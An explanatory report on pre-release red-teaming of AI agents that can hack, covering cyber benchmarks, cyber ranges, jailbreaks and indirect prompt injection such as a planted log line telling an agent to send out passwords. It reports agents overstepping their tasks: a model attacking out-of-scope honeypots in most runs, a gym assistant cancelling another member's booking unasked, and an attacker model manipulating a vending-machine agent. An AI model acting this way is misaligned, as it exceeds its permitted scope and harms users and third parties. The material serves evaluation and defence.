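# Red-Teaming AI Agents with Frontier Hacking Ability Before Release

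## What does red-teaming a hacking-capable AI agent involve?

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately attacking it or creating situations in which it is likely to fail. AI developers and the outside specialists they work with red-team a model before release to try to find its failures before anyone else does. Since early 2026, the hardest cases have been AI agents that can find and exploit flaws in software. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that works through many steps on its own. Testers want to know what such an agent can do, what other people could make it do, and what it might do unasked.

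Suppose a shipping company asks an agent to check its network for weaknesses and report back. The company gives the agent a command line, an ordinary employee's login and a list of the machines it may touch. The agent scans a server, reads the result, tries something, fails, and tries something else. After some hours it finds a flaw in the server's software that the software's maker does not know about. Security specialists call this a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. The agent still has to produce an exploit, a working way to use the flaw to gain access or control.

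A cautious company would first run the agent on a copy of its network inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain the agent's actions. The agent's developer will also have added safeguards to prevent harm in use: refusals trained into the model, classifiers (separate models that flag or block harmful requests and outputs), monitoring, and limits on who gets access. Safeguards are hard to design for this kind of work because the company and an attacker can make the same request, word for word. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US House subcommittee, called the underlying abilities "inherently dual-use". Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the large AI developers support.

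### From chat windows to agents

The term "red-teaming" comes from Cold War military exercises in which a red team played the enemy. Computer security professionals adopted it for staged break-ins, and AI developers later used it for trying to get a chat model to produce something it should refuse. At first that mostly meant people typing prompts, but by 2024 researchers were using models for part of the work. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes using a language model to generate goals for an attacker, then training an attacker model with extra reward for attacks unlike its earlier ones.

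When an AI agent fails, it may already have sent an email or deleted a file, whereas a chat model's failure leaves only text or an image, which may be harmful but does nothing further by itself. This ability to act also makes an agent worth attacking, as OpenAI noted of its own browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) describes how the law firm tests agent products. The testers first set the scope, the test accounts and the conditions for stopping. They then give the agent a goal without telling it how to get there, put a controlled obstacle in its way, and watch whether it asks for help, stops, or treats the obstacle as another technical problem to solve. They test the whole product, including its tools, permissions and accumulated context, because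 functions that look harmless on their own can combine in ways nobody planned for. ZwillGen gives no counts, so its account is better evidence of how such testing works than of how often agents fail.

AI agents have only recently developed serious hacking ability. Meserole's testimony traces it from 2024, when an agent in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found and patched a flaw in the database program SQLite. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days using the leading models at the time. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking exercises. Meserole sees this as a steady trend that should have surprised nobody, and the progress does look gradual.

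### Four questions about one agent

A capability test measures whether an agent can carry out a serious attack when it tries. For the shipping company's agent, that means finding the flaw in the server, writing the exploit and moving into the rest of the network. Testers usually switch the safeguards off, since a refusal would hide the agent's ability. Agents vary in this ability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol found bugs in the browsers Chromium and Firefox, along with some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own under the test conditions. Ten weeks later OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the newer model's tests and safeguards, put Astra at "Critical", the capability threshold for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding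 each step.

Testers pose as malicious users to see whether the agent will help them break into a network. They might falsely claim to own a shipping company's network, in which case the agent should refuse. They look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Developers do not expect to stop every such attempt. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that ruling out universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, was likely impossible. It said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

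Red-teamers test whether an outsider can hijack the agent through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads to turn it against its user. For example, an honest user might make a legitimate request, but someone has planted a line in a log file telling the agent to send the company's passwords elsewhere. (In direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the developer's or operator's instructions.) The outsider needs no account with the developer and may never use the agent directly. Meserole says the danger is greatest when one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent that checks networks could hardly do its job without at least two of these. Removing one makes the agent safer but less useful, and Meserole leaves that decision to whoever deploys it.

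Testers also check whether an agent will overstep its task unprompted, even without a malicious user. For example, an agent that cannot get into the server it was told to test might turn to a machine outside its assigned targets. ZwillGen describes a mild real case from Australia, where a gym member asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant found a way to book beyond the permitted dates. Without being asked, it also cancelled another member's hold, which moved its own user up the waiting list. Testers look for this behaviour with a propensity test, which measures what an agent does when it could overstep. One type, the honeypot test, plants a tempting target outside the assigned task.

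### Why one good answer does not settle the rest

Published results from 2026 show that the four answers do not always go together, so a developer cannot measure one and infer the others.

A reassuring result on a test of hacking ability is little evidence of an agent's restraint. GPT-5.6 Sol was a weaker hacker than GPT-6 Astra by OpenAI's own threshold. OpenAI then gave both models a honeypot test built from some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did. OpenAI chose problems likely to provoke cheating and ran the test without its production safeguards, and it warns that Astra's zero does not establish that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere. The figures are therefore a weak forecast of everyday conduct, but they do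 show that the more capable of two models can be less inclined to overstep.

Sol also shows that resistance to hijacking is separate from restraint. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) described Sol as the company's most robust model yet against prompt injection, with scores above 97% on several indirect-injection benchmarks. Yet Sol went after the honeypots in more than half of its runs, so teaching a model to ignore injected instructions evidently doesn't determine what it will do on its own initiative. Restraint doesn't guarantee resistance to hijacking either. Astra never went after the honeypots in that test, but when the testing company Gray Swan tried a set of curated injection attacks on it, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed within 15 attempts was 8.5%, averaged across scenarios, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

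Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, most clearly show the difference between what a model can do and what users can get it to do. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic credited Mythos 5 with the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model at the time. Fable 5, with its classifiers on, made no progress on Anthropic's offensive hacking tasks. Those runs included no attempt to evade the classifiers, so they show only that the classifiers block people who ask openly. Jailbreak testing therefore has to follow. A classifier tuned to hacking requests also might not stop an agent from following a planted instruction to email a spreadsheet to a stranger, because that request does not look like hacking.

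An agent's hacking ability determines how much damage its failures can do. An outsider who hijacks an agent gains whatever access the company gave it, which may already be harmful. If the agent can also write exploits, the outsider may be able to use it to gain more access.

### Whose hacking ability?

Phrases such as "frontier-level offensive capability" can refer to the hacking ability of the agent being tested, as with the shipping company's agent, or of the attacker it faces. The attacker often has this ability because it is itself a strong model.

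GPT-Red is an example of a strong model used as an attacker. OpenAI trained it against a group of defender models. GPT-Red earned reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned reward for resisting while still finishing their tasks, so each side had to improve as the other did. In OpenAI's rerun of an earlier indirect prompt injection contest, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The target was GPT-5.1, which was already old by then, so the result is better evidence of GPT-Red's advantage over people than of how vulnerable current agents are. GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got it to cut prices and cancel another customer's order. These attacks test skill at manipulating other models rather than breaking into networks, and there is no obvious reason why a model strong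 in one must be strong in the other.

Both meanings can apply at once. The shipping company's agent may be a highly capable hacker, and another model may have written the line planted in its log file, refining the wording over many attempts. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house, but it cannot restrict access to other developers' models. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, an in-house group that stress-tests AI systems, reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits autonomously and was released without meaningful safeguards. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, but if its assessment is right, testing an agent only against human amateurs will make it look more secure than it is.

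### What "before release" means

A model can be in use long before the public sees it, and the four questions weigh differently at each stage.

The developer's own staff use the model first, as a coding agent or in experiments. Few of these users are malicious, but the model has many chances to overstep. For Astra, OpenAI's rules required safeguards even at this stage, and the company had already tightened its controls after a security incident during testing that involved the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model and monitored all its tool use, with alerts going to people who could stop it. Before staff could use the model, it also had to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before widening internal access.

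In a limited release, the developer chooses the users. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) describes how Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and others received Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own products. OpenAI also started with a limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, at the US government's request, but said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Choosing the users reduces the risk of misuse, but does much less to prevent hijacking, because a trusted user's agent still reads untrusted files.

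General release gives the paying public access to the model, but seldom to all of its abilities. Fable 5 went to everyone, while Mythos 5 went to a small group. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserved Astra's most powerful cybersecurity abilities for a few trusted testers. A test result therefore means little unless readers know which safeguards were on and which users would get that version.

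The main models in the 2026 tests came out between April and November. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April (Willison, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 on 23 April (*Introducing GPT-5.5*, 2026) and opened it to outside developers through its programming interface (API) a day later. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 alongside Fable 5 on 9 June (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). It later suspended access to both and then restored it; Gangwar (*Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026) attributes the suspension to government directives. GPT-5.6 Sol went to trusted partners on 26 June and, according to 9to5Mac, more widely in July. GPT-6 Astra went to selected organisations on 3 September, and paying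 users and developers were due to get it within days. Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, and Anthropic invites organisations doing beneficial cybersecurity or biomedical work to apply for it (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex and its API (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026).

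## How do testers find out whether an agent can discover and exploit software flaws?

Testers use a range of increasingly realistic capability tests. In the easiest, the agent attacks a small system built to be broken into. In harder tests, it is given a real flaw that the software's maker has already fixed and must write an exploit for it. In the hardest, it is given a current product and a goal, and nobody knows beforehand whether the product can be broken into. The more realistic tests are better evidence of what the agent could do in a real attack, but they are harder to score and repeat.

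### Capture-the-flag tasks

A capture-the-flag task is a hacking exercise in which the agent gets a self-contained target with a weakness somewhere in it and passes if it retrieves a hidden piece of data, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. Claude Mythos Preview had completed all of them by April.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, keeps its own set of tasks, graded from beginner to expert. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate for that model on these tasks, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Passing an expert-level task shows real ability, but each task tests only one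 skill. An intruder in a company network has to chain dozens of steps, and testers measure that ability separately in simulated networks called cyber ranges.

AISI's later report, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives a higher success rate than the 73%. Mythos Preview succeeds on every attempt at the six longest tasks in a suite of self-contained exercises, with only 2.5 million tokens for each. Experts would need an estimated eight hours or more for any of the six. The two figures cover different selections of tasks. The 73% is for tasks grouped by difficulty, while the later figure is for tasks grouped by how long people take, and AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly. AISI had also received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, and got stronger cyber results from it. The report doesn't separate the effect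 of the newer checkpoint from that of the task selection, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the model improved on the expert-level tasks or correct the earlier score.

### Bringing out an agent's full ability

A low score can mean that an agent lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Testers try to bring out abilities through elicitation, which means giving the agent suitable tools, good instructions and a large enough computing budget.

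A model's success rate depends heavily on its token budget. AISI caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and accepts that this understates what they can do. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth every time. Models succeed so often without the cap that AISI can no longer estimate the task length at which they start to fail.

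The software around the model also matters, though less predictably. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) ran models through the same plain interface, then with coaching partway through, and then through command-line tools from the models' developers. With OpenAI's tool, GPT-5.5 went from partial to full control on a single flaw. Coaching helped some models and hurt others. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for their developers, allows for this by reporting the result from whichever agent software did best, as it explains in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

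Testers switch the safeguards off for the same reason. The generally released version of GPT-6 Astra refuses to write even demonstration exploits, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI would therefore have learned little from testing that version about the harm the model could do if its safeguards failed.

This means that the published scores describe an agent most customers will never have. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports its results for "Daybreak Blue", a tier of the company's access programme for cyber defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes that tier, for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, as access without system-level guardrails. Astra may still have kept some refusals trained into the model itself, in which case its scores could understate its ability. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a similar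 warning about a December test with safeguards disabled.

### Writing an exploit for a known flaw

When a software maker fixes a flaw, anyone who can see the changed code can try to work out what was wrong with the old version. Users remain exposed until they install the fix. Old flaws also make convenient test material, because testers know that the flaw exists and can check an exploit against the unfixed software.

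Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench from 41 such flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. The agent gets the source code from before the fix, a short description of the flaw, the fix and ordinary debugging tools, but no example of an attack. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher to submit a working exploit for any of these flaws.

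Many earlier tests counted a crash as a success. Lee and Brumley think this skips the hard part, which is getting from a crash to control, so they split the process into 16 steps that a program checks automatically. The agent starts by reaching the flawed code. Later steps include causing a crash, gaining some control inside the engine's protective boundary, getting outside that boundary, and finally running code of the agent's choosing. Their results from May 2026 support their view. The eight publicly available models routinely reached the flawed code and caused crashes, but only GPT-5.5 got past the boundary and took control of the program's execution, and it did so on just one flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws.

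*ExploitGym* (2026) covers more kinds of software. The version OpenAI used has 869 challenges from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into an attack that runs code on a remote machine and retrieves a flag. Partial progress earns nothing, and an AI judge checks that the agent used the intended flaw instead of a shortcut. In the original study, Mythos Preview solved 157 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 120, with standard defences off and a two-hour limit. Turning the defences on cut the success rates substantially, though not to zero. Lee and Brumley criticise the time limit because some models got through about eight times as many turns as others in those two hours, so a slow connection to the provider could look like a lack of skill.

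By September, Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for Sol. OpenAI gave each model five attempts at every flaw and full marks if any attempt ended with the model running its own code. Astra therefore ran its own code at least once on each of the 41 challenges, though not always through the flaw it had been given. Sol's score includes credit for partial progress, so it isn't the percentage of challenges on which Sol ran its own code.

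OpenAI treats the perfect score with caution because the flaws in ExploitBench are public and Astra may have seen them in its training data, a problem that testers call contamination. In one attempt that OpenAI describes, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different old flaw in the same engine, and exploited that one. The attempt still earned full marks. (ExploitGym's judge ought to have rejected it.) This is poor evidence that Astra can work from an unfamiliar flaw, although a real attacker would be happy with the result.

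To deal with this, OpenAI built a new test set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. On ExploitGym, which uses older flaws but gives no partial credit, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%.

Some of the drop from 100% to 39% may be because the model relied on memory in the original test, but the two tests also differ in other ways. The fresh set measures only whether the model can run its own code, and it includes official releases of Chrome as well as the engine alone. OpenAI also warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow the model to run code at all, so the highest possible score is unknown. Since 39% of 20 is 7.8, the figure seems to be an average over repeated attempts, whereas the original score uses the best of five.

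Sol's 5.5% also needs adjusting, because OpenAI attributes it to the 300-turn limit and Sol reached 11.5% in similar runs that hit fewer limits. Against the 11.5% score, Astra's lead shrinks from about sevenfold to a little over threefold, which is still a big improvement for one generation of models.

During this test, Astra also found two zero-days (flaws nobody had reported) and used them in its exploits, although the task was only to exploit the flaws it had been given. These finds are the best evidence that memorisation doesn't explain all of Astra's results, since it can hardly have memorised write-ups of unreported flaws.

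### Finding flaws nobody has reported

A few of OpenAI's tests focus on the skills needed to find flaws, which differ from those needed to exploit them. SEC-bench Pro measures whether an agent can find flaws in large JavaScript engines, using 183 that researchers have already confirmed. Astra scored 85.4% and Sol 79.1%, after OpenAI repaired the public version's grading, which did not reliably identify the part of the code that caused the problem. SRE-Bench tests whether an agent can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. The programs are private, so the models should not have seen them in training. Astra solved 88.0% at the first attempt and Sol 55.9%.

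OpenAI's Sandbox Bench comes closer to real discovery. Its 22 challenges use software inspired by components of OpenAI's internal systems, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. The agent gets the source code and has to recover a flag. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and Sol on one. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on any of these components alone, because further layers of containment surround them.

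In most of these tests, somebody knows that a flaw is there. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes an attempt to test agents without knowing this in advance. The agent gets a real system, such as a phone, a router or a database, along with a fixed starting position and a goal. For example, it may have to read a private file on a phone, starting from an ordinary app with no special permissions. Irregular plants no flaw and suggests no route. It hides a flag that the agent can see only after reaching the goal, so it can verify a success without knowing the solution beforehand. Some challenges use older software with known flaws, and Irregular marks these separately because they measure exploitation, not discovery.

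Nobody can be sure how hard a challenge is if nobody has solved it. Irregular therefore estimates the difficulty beforehand from factors such as how closely experts have already examined the code, what access the agent starts with and how strong the defences are. It then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. It also looks for partial progress. For example, a phone's browser should not be able to detect which apps are on the phone, so Irregular installs an app with a distinctive name. If that name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably got past a restriction, even if it never reaches the goal.

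Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two OpenAI models on the same version of the test:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

The total rose about two and a half times, but progress was very uneven across difficulty levels. Astra's success rate was more than four times Sol's on Easy challenges, but only double on Medium ones. Most Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved. The clearest change is that Astra now usually succeeds at the challenges Irregular expected to be easy.

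The table also raises doubts about the difficulty labels. If they were accurate, both models' success rates should fall as the challenges get harder, but Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular acknowledges that any single prediction can be wrong and recommends judging a model across the whole suite. That is sensible, but it doesn't help much if an entire band is easier than its label suggests.

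The zeros for Elite challenges don't prove much either, since there are only seven. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of solving each would still fail all seven nearly half the time, assuming the challenges are independent. Irregular's observation that Astra made no successful attack on a fully hardened target is more informative, although it comes from the same evaluation.

Comparisons with earlier results also need care. In July, Irregular reported that Sol had solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges (just under 10%). Two months later, the same model scored 15%. The set had grown by then, and real systems change from week to week as makers fix old flaws and researchers publish new ones. Irregular therefore accepts comparisons only between models tested on the same version of the suite at the same time. Comparing Astra's September score with Sol's July score would have exaggerated Astra's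 improvement over Sol.

The total also gives every solved challenge the same weight, although the flaws differ greatly in importance. Irregular describes them only in general terms. One, in a widely used database system, let an attacker who could reach the server over a network run commands on it. Another let a phone app alter or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. A third was in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox for that challenge. On an ordinary computer, the attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox.

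On Irregular's other suites, Astra improved in some areas but not in others. One of these suites, CyScenarioBench, tests whether an agent can carry out an attack with many stages and adapt when something goes wrong. Sol's average success rate was 27% and Astra's was 59%. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, but the average matters more for an attacker who gets only one try.

The Atomic Challenges test individual skills, including evasion, the ability to avoid detection by security and monitoring tools. Astra averaged 52% on evasion and Sol 51%. In July, Irregular had put Sol at 56% and GPT-5.5 at 54%, so there is no sign of progress over three models. Astra was much better than Sol at breaking in, however. In the September comparison, it reached 100% both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, up from Sol's 94% and 85%. The lack of progress on evasion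 is reassuring only for companies that monitor their networks.

Irregular estimates that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. An attacker with a fixed budget could afford more attempts, so a moderate success rate is less reassuring than it looks.

### Leaving the agent alone with a browser

For its most realistic assessment, OpenAI had its own security experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both hardened against attack. OpenAI provided source code, working copies of the software, common research tools and web access. Astra ran at its "Ultra" reasoning setting and could direct up to 64 other agents. OpenAI forbade the experts to steer Astra away from dead ends or share their own ideas, two things that people who use AI to look for flaws normally do. The experts supervised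 only for safety and to check the results.

Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The finished exploit escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In less than 12 hours, Astra also wrote an exploit for the operating system that gave an ordinary user full control.

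Passing this test is more persuasive than any benchmark score, because the targets were real, the flaws were new and the experts gave no technical help. But Astra's success was shown on only two targets, and OpenAI doesn't report how many other products it tried or how often Astra would succeed again. The result shows that Astra can find and exploit new flaws in real products, and it contributed to OpenAI's decision that the model had reached its Critical threshold.

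It also seems to conflict with Irregular's finding of no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Neither company explains the difference. Elicitation is a plausible reason: OpenAI allowed more than a day of work, dozens of helper agents and access to the web, while Irregular's tests ran without the public internet. The two companies may also define "hardened" differently. Whatever the reason, Irregular's result doesn't establish a limit on what Astra can do with more resources.

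### Telling the maintainers

A test on a real product can leave testers with a working attack on software that millions of people use. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maintainers privately and withholds the details from the public while they prepare a fix.

After the browser and operating-system tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports on the flaws and propose fixes, then passed the findings to the maintainers. It has not named the products. In September it was still disclosing the two V8 zero-days and working through the flaws in Sandbox Bench. Irregular said in July that it had disclosed all the flaws Sol found, and in September that it was disclosing the ones Astra found. Neither company gives a deadline for the fixes or says how many users have received them, so outsiders can't tell how long these products stayed exposed. Irregular has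 promised a fuller account of its disclosure process.

Even when developers fix a flaw quickly, attackers can exploit it before users receive the fix. In one of Irregular's tests, Sol had to run code outside a sandbox. The software's developers had added a fix to their code 55 minutes before the test began, but the installed version didn't have it yet. Sol noticed the change, suspected that it concerned security, and built a working exploit within five hours of the fix. The developers released the fix to users four days later. Maintainers may no longer have the days or weeks they are used to between publishing a fix and seeing an attack.

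Disclosure also makes a challenge unusable for testing whether an agent can discover the flaw, because a later model may have read about it. Irregular therefore has to keep updating its targets, which is partly why its scores from different months aren't comparable.

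## Can an agent break into a whole company network on its own?

An agent can break into a whole simulated network on its own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest test network in every run that finished, without human help. Before April, no model had finished even an easier one. However, the models faced no security staff, and a setup mistake let them start further inside the network than AISI intended.

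### From one machine to many

An exploit for one server gets an intruder into only that server. The shipping company's customer records are probably on another machine, and the first server may not be able to reach it directly. The intruder has to work out what else is on the network, get into a second machine and use it to reach a third, while keeping track of what has already failed.

Testers reproduce a company network in a cyber range. *ARCeR* (2025), a paper on building ranges automatically, cites the US standards agency NIST, which defines a range as an interactive simulation of an organisation's network, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. Security staff trained on ranges long before anyone tested AI agents on them.

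Long chains of steps are unforgiving. An agent that got each step right 95% of the time, and could never recover from a mistake, would finish 32 steps in a row only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. Real steps aren't independent of each other, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains how a model can do very well on single tasks and still fail on a range. Recovery changes the odds a great deal, because an agent that notices a dead end can go back and try something else. (CyScenarioBench, the test of many-stage attacks from Irregular, also measures this.)

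### Setting up and scoring a run

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in detail because its ranges are meant for other researchers to reuse. Its eight simulated company networks contain 156 internal machines. For each run, the software deploys an isolated network and gives the agent an entry point, then resets everything afterward so that one attempt can't affect the next. Every agent gets the same instructions and step limit. A separate program checks any reported success against evidence from the running systems, so an agent can't pass just by claiming to have got in.

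Testers also have to decide how much to tell the agent. In the hardest version of these tasks, the agent gets only the address of the entry machine. An easier version adds a map of the network, and the easiest adds a list of known flaws and some hints. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, did best of the six systems tested, solving 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks, and 46.3% with more concrete hints. Working out where to look was evidently a fair part of the difficulty.

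Some of these networks include defences, such as antivirus software and decoy machines meant only to catch intruders. The agents got round some of the defences on individual machines, but they triggered decoys and left warning signs that a security team could have spotted. In June, Liu and colleagues concluded that the leading systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. Their scores predate both Astra models, but the observations about decoys and warning signs are still useful because AISI's own ranges have had no defenders.

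AISI limits each run on a range by tokens instead of steps. The limit is up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap it uses to compare models on single tasks. On its older ranges, AISI planned an attack in advance, divided it into steps and counted how many the agent completed. Counting steps makes it possible to compare weak models even when none of them finishes the attack.

A run this long produces more text than a model can consider at once. When AISI and Irregular gave models very large budgets on single tasks, they added a way to compact the run's history. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes its version as a tool that let the model keep track of more of what it had already done.

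### Seven models on two networks

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It tests them on a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 averaged 1.7 steps on the company network, while Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 averaged 9.8. Each generation did better than the previous one on the same budget, so longer runs alone don't explain the improvement.

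The best single run reached 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, so the last ten steps made up more than half of the work. A high average number of steps can therefore overstate a model's progress, since the model may have completed many of the quick steps and still be far from controlling the network.

Progress on the industrial system was much slower. The newest models were the first to complete any steps reliably. They averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

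### What a bigger budget buys

AISI found that performance rose log-linearly with the amount of computing used in each run, so each doubling of that amount added about the same number of completed steps.

Opus 4.6 makes a convenient example. It averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. The largest gain AISI reported from raising the budget to 100 million was 59%, which would take Opus 4.6 to about 15.6 steps. AISI later gave its average at that budget as 16, so the two figures agree after rounding. The relationship is then roughly:

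steps completed ≈ 9.8 + 5.8 × log₁₀(tokens ÷ 10 million)

A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so each doubling adds roughly 1.75 steps. The formula gives 11.5 steps at 20 million tokens and 13.3 at 40 million. Going from 10 to 20 million takes an extra 10 million tokens, while the same gain takes an extra 50 million when starting from 50 million. AISI saw no plateau up to 100 million tokens, but each further step took more tokens than the last.

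AISI worries that anyone directing the agent can raise its token budget, since this takes money but no technical skill. In the single-task tests with budgets of up to 50 million tokens, AISI put the average cost at only around $10 per run and the maximum below $60.

A small token budget can also hide an ability completely. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the 32-step attack until it had at least 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could finish with more. AISI has found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. They need millions for an hour of human work and billions for a week.

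Even so, a better model can help more than a larger token budget. Anthropic's next tested model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens. Opus 4.6 would need about 1.3 billion tokens to match that average if its trend continued beyond 100 million. AISI did not run Opus 4.6 with that many tokens, and the later steps take longer, so this is only a rough estimate of the improvement.

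### The first completed attacks

AISI calls the 32-step range "The Last Ones". It has around 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder, and the agent starts without any login details. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By then, AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours, up from 14 in the study of seven models, although the attack still had 32 steps.

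GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the model finished in 2 of 10 runs. In later testing by AISI, GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 runs and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10.

Ten runs are too few to rank models this close together. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so even the rise from three completions to six might be luck. The results show much more clearly that models from two companies could now complete a task that no model had completed before April.

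A 30% success rate may be good enough for an attacker, because five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. Attempts on a range don't affect each other, but a failed attempt on a real company might alert its staff and make the next one harder.

The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the industrial range, "Cooling Tower". It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

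Both networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network would be. They were small and undefended, the agent started with access to them, and it was not penalised for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI therefore limited its April conclusion to small, weakly defended networks where an attacker already has access. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

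### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. The range simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has automated security controls and follows many standard defensive practices.

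Most importantly, AISI did not plant a way into Zero Energy, so nobody could be sure that a successful attack was possible until a model managed one. If every model had failed, AISI would have struggled to tell whether the models were too weak or the network had no usable vulnerability. The Last Ones did not have this problem because AISI had built the attack route itself.

The results left no such doubt:

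| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

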